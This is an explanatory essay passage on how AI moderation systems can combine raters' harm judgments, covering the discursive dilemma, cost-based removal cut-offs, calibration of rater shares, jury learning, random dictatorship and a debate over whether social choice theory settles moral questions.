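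They look for a rule that turns degrees of belief into yes/no beliefs and meets four conditions. It must work for every coherent set of percentages, give complete and consistent beliefs, decide each question from its own percentage alone, and leave the beliefs unchanged if every percentage is already 0 or 100. No such rule exists when the questions are richly connected. The proof applies the rule to shares of votes, which turns it into a voting procedure. This procedure uses only the shares, so it treats all raters equally. But by the judgment-aggregation version of Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship can meet the corresponding conditions, and a dictatorship doesn't treat raters equally. The zero cut-off still works for a plain OR form because the form has fewer connections than this theorem requires.

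In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn worked in the opposite direction, using results on the lottery paradox to prove a variation of List and Pettit's theorem. Their version also covers some procedures in which the votes on one question affect the label of another.

Dietrich and List then relax the conditions one at a time. Letting the software leave some questions undecided helps little if it must still accept everything its accepted answers imply, because the only cut-off left for richly connected questions is 100%. If it may ignore some of those implications, the supermajority threshold described earlier is enough.

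Another option is to tolerate mild contradictions. Dietrich and List measure how blatant a contradiction is by the smallest number of answers needed to produce it. With a 50% cut-off, no two answers conflict, so the software never outputs both "biased" and "not harmful". On an OR form with 16 criteria, a contradiction takes 17 answers. Such a contradiction may be forgivable in a person with thousands of beliefs, but less so in a platform that shows a user 16 "no" answers and a removal notice on the same screen.

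They think the most promising approach is to let the answer to one question depend on the percentages for others. The premise-based procedure and the median rule both do this, and they need only the predicted percentages.

A rule by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb uses a different cut-off for each case. The cut-off is the probability of a statement that stays more likely than not given any information compatible with it. In the driving-advice case, only a statement with a probability of 100% qualifies, so the software accepts "harmful" and leaves the criteria undecided. Suppose instead that 60% of raters tick only "unfair bias", 15% tick only "misinformation" and 25% tick nothing. "Biased and nothing else" then qualifies with a probability of 60%, and the software can consistently accept "biased", "not misinformation" and "harmful". To find such statements, the software needs the predicted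 share of raters who would submit each complete form.

### Acting on the verdict alone

Many systems need only one decision per item. The developer can then apply the cut-off to the predicted verdict share and leave the criterion shares as percentages. This is the conclusion-based procedure with an adjustable quota. With a 50% cut-off, the platform removes a post if more than half of raters would call it harmful. With a 20% cut-off, it removes a post if more than 20% would.

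A single yes/no answer has no other answer to contradict. The platform can also give the author some explanation, for example that about a third of reviewers would object to the advice about amber lights, a third to the joke and a third to the statistic. This is more informative than three "no" answers.

### Setting the cut-off from costs

Let $q$ be the probability that a reply is harmful. Leaving a harmful reply up costs $c_{FN}$ (a false negative), and removing a harmless one costs $c_{FP}$ (a false positive). If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost is $q\,c_{FN}$ for leaving the reply up and $(1-q)\,c_{FP}$ for removing it. Removal is therefore cheaper when

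$$q > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a missed harm is 20 times as bad, it is about 5%. If 100 replies each have a 30% probability of being harmful and a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, then at the four-to-one ratio the expected loss is 120 units for leaving them all up and 70 for removing them all. The platform should therefore remove them, even though most are harmless.

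This cut-off should apply to the action rather than to every question. Suppose 15% of raters object to a reply on one criterion, a different 15% on a second, and another 15% on a third. A 20% cut-off on every question would label the reply "no" on each criterion but "harmful" overall, because 45% of raters object to it.

A developer who thinks some harms are worse than others can give each criterion its own cost. Suppose meeting criterion $k$ adds a cost of $c_k$ if the reply stays up, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the reply meets it. Removal is then cheaper when

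$$\sum_k c_k\,p_k > c_{FP}\,(1-q).$$

For example, suppose the loss is 50 for missing dangerous instructions, 2 for missing bias, 4 for missing misinformation and 1 for removing a harmless reply. A reply has a 2% chance of containing dangerous instructions, a 10% chance of bias and a 5% chance of misinformation, and a 15% chance of containing at least one of the three. The expected loss is 1.4 if the reply stays up and 0.85 if it is removed, so the software removes it. A rule that removed replies only when the chance of any harm reached 20% would have kept it. The calculation uses all the probabilities and doesn't round any of them to a yes or no before the decision, so it can't produce conflicting answers.

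The same method can handle a third action, human review. If a review carries a loss of 0.4 units and is always correct, then with the four-to-one ratio, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to answer below 10%, refuse above 60% and send everything between to a reviewer.

### When a share is not a probability of harm

The formula needs a probability of harm, but the model predicts the share of raters who flag a reply, which can be very different. Suppose each rater is 70% accurate at judging whether a statistic is false, and raters make independent errors. In a large population, about 30% will flag any given genuine statistic and about 70% will flag any given false one. A share of 30% therefore means that the statistic is almost certainly genuine, but a 20% cut-off on the share would remove every reply that contains a statistic.

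Vote shares from small panels can also mislead. Suppose one statistic in ten is false. If four of five such raters flag a statistic, the probability that it is false is about 59%, even though 80% of the raters flagged it. If two of the five flag it, the probability is under 5%, even though 40% flagged it.

Under prescriptive annotation, the developer can correct for this by having the policy team judge a sample of items. If the team finds harm in 8% of the items with a predicted share of around 30%, the software should treat that share as an 8% probability of harm. The developer needs to repeat the check when the raters, the guidelines or the kind of text changes.

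If no fact settles whether a reply is harmful, the share is only the proportion of people who would object, not the probability that the reply is harmful. The formula still works, but it now weighs some readers' interests against others'. Suppose each person who objects loses $c_{FN}$ if the reply is shown, and everyone else loses $c_{FP}$ if it is removed. Removing replies above the cut-off then minimizes readers' total loss. A 20% cut-off means that one objection counts as much as four people's interest in reading the reply. This assumes that the raters represent the readers and that one person's losses can be added to another's.

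A low total can also hide who is harmed. If the same 15% of readers object to every joke about their nationality, a 20% cut-off never protects them.

### Choosing a panel when the system is in use

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a predicted distribution shows how many people disagree, but not who they are or why. Their system instead predicts each rater's answer and lets the developer decide whose answers count.

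They used a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, from 0 to 4, with five people per comment. Their model combines a language model with the kind of recommender system that predicts which films a user will like. It learns from the comment and the rater's demographic groups and past answers.

The developer describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It then takes the median of the 100 averages, and can also report how many juries would have decided differently. The composition can change with the topic, so a comment about a religion could go to a jury with more members of that religion. The software can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse a decision.

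The researchers compared the system with a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment. The figures are average errors on the scale from 0 to 4.

| What the model predicts | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| One Black rater's rating | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| The average rating of ten people | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The standard classifier is bound to do worse at predicting individual ratings, so a more informative comparison is with a version of the new model that was given each rater's demographic groups but not their identity. That version's error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual raters. This fits the finding that most disagreement about toxicity is within demographic groups.

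Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. These gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset. On average, a jury changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose labels changed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

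The 13.6% doesn't show that the new decisions were better. It also combines the effects of replacing the panel and replacing the model. Comparing the chosen juries with randomly drawn ones in the same model would show how much jury composition matters.

Jury learning also does not resolve the discursive dilemma. The jurors in this study answered only one question, so the jury could not contradict itself. If the software predicted each juror's answers to a whole harm form and took the majority answer to every question, the jury's answers could be inconsistent, as the three raters' were. The developer would still have to choose a procedure for combining the forms.

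Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the further risk that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position on policy and to deflect blame for its decisions. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try other compositions.

### Graded responses and personal settings

Besides answering or refusing, a chatbot can often add a warning, leave out one dangerous detail, or present several views. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest having software generate many candidate responses, simulate how a representative group would rate them, and return the winner. With a voting rule that picks several winners, the chatbot could list, say, three typical answers. On a controversial question, the chatbot could also vary its answer from one conversation to the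 next, since any single answer will leave something out.

Randomizing the decision works less well for removals. If 30% of people would call a certain kind of post harmful, keeping every such post conflicts with a randomly chosen person's judgment 30% of the time. Removing 30% of them at random does so 42% of the time, and it treats identical posts differently.

Random choice has an advantage for linked questions if the software draws one rater and adopts that rater's whole form, because the labels are then as consistent as the form. On average, the labels also match the share of raters who gave each answer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this procedure, called random dictatorship, for models that choose between two options. They show that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences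 and that the system follows any preference everyone shares. Their proof assumes that a weighted sum of an option's features can express how much each person values it. An author whose post is randomly assigned a strict rater's judgment may still find the procedure unfair.

Another option is to let users choose their own cut-offs. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, defend this for personal devices, using the economist Amartya Sen's principle that some matters are for the individual to decide. If someone considers nudity wrong, their phone can block nude images. Having all users vote on what counts as acceptable would violate that person's autonomy.

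Personal settings work best when the person who chooses the setting also bears the harm. A reader can decide how many rude jokes to see, but a user who asks for instructions to build a weapon shouldn't set the cut-off for receiving them. Conitzer and colleagues discuss the related idea of building separate systems for different groups. They warn that it could divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for everybody, and that systems with different goals could conflict.

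### Whether combining judgments avoids the moral question

Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers can't avoid the moral decision about what is harmful by asking people and combining their answers. Somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to record and weigh them, and which procedure to use. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject such procedures, but they worry that a trained model can hide these decisions.

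One example is a platform that must decide whether to censor the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War. In one version, software marks how each option fares on three considerations.

| | Protecting children | Access to public-domain material | Preserving history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor the photo | favourable | neutral | unfavourable |
| Leave it up | unfavourable | favourable | favourable |

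If an option needs at least two favourable marks, leaving the photo up is the only option permitted. If one unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permitted. The marks are the same in both cases, so the threshold decides the outcome. Likewise, two teams with identical predictions will treat a reply with a predicted share of 30% differently if one uses a cut-off of 20% and the other 50%.

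Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful about what social choice theory can contribute. Developers who train on many people's feedback already combine it, usually without examining how, and the theory offers methods whose properties researchers have studied for decades. Conitzer and colleagues cite List and Pettit's work as an example of the field both identifying inconsistent results and providing tools to prevent them.

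In one of their examples, three raters score a response from 0 to 10, and their honest scores are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but the first rater can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 whether that rater reports 3 or 0. A developer who expects raters to exaggerate therefore has a good reason to use the median.

Another of their examples partly supports Baum and Slavkovik. Twenty-three voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods each produce a different winner. Theory can explain which qualities each method favors in a winner, but someone has to decide which of those qualities matter.

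The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Conitzer and colleagues accept that developers must still decide who the stakeholders are and how to weigh their input, and both papers question whether everyone's input should always count equally. They still disagree about how much moral judgment is needed after the theory has been applied, and harm labels seem to need a good deal. The theory can rule out a positive cut-off for every question on an OR form, and the cost formula can translate 20% into a ratio of four to one, but neither can establish whether that ratio is right for an offensive joke.

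The procedures that Wojtowicz and colleagues derive divide the work in the same way. A planner chooses a limit on how much the system may harm any person or group, and the procedure then finds the model that brings the greatest total benefit within that limit.

### What the developer gains by waiting

Distributional targets remove the contradiction from the training data, but they mostly postpone the choice of procedure. If the system only has to take one action, the developer can apply a cut-off to the verdict share or calculate expected loss, and no contradiction can arise. If the system also has to give yes/no reasons for that action, the developer still has to choose among the premise-based procedure, the median rule and the others.

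The delay is still useful because a team with predicted shares can change the quota by editing one number, whereas with hard labels it would have to rebuild the labels and retrain the model. Before changing the quota, the team can count how many decisions would change and read some of them. It can also use different cut-offs for different purposes, such as 5% for sending a reply to a reviewer and 50% for removing the reply.

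The team should record who chose each cut-off, how bad they assumed each kind of mistake to be, and whether they read the share as a probability of harm or as the proportion of people who object. Otherwise the cut-off may simply be a default in the code. Using a default of 50% for a probability of harm amounts to assuming that leaving up instructions for a weapon is no worse than removing a harmless joke.
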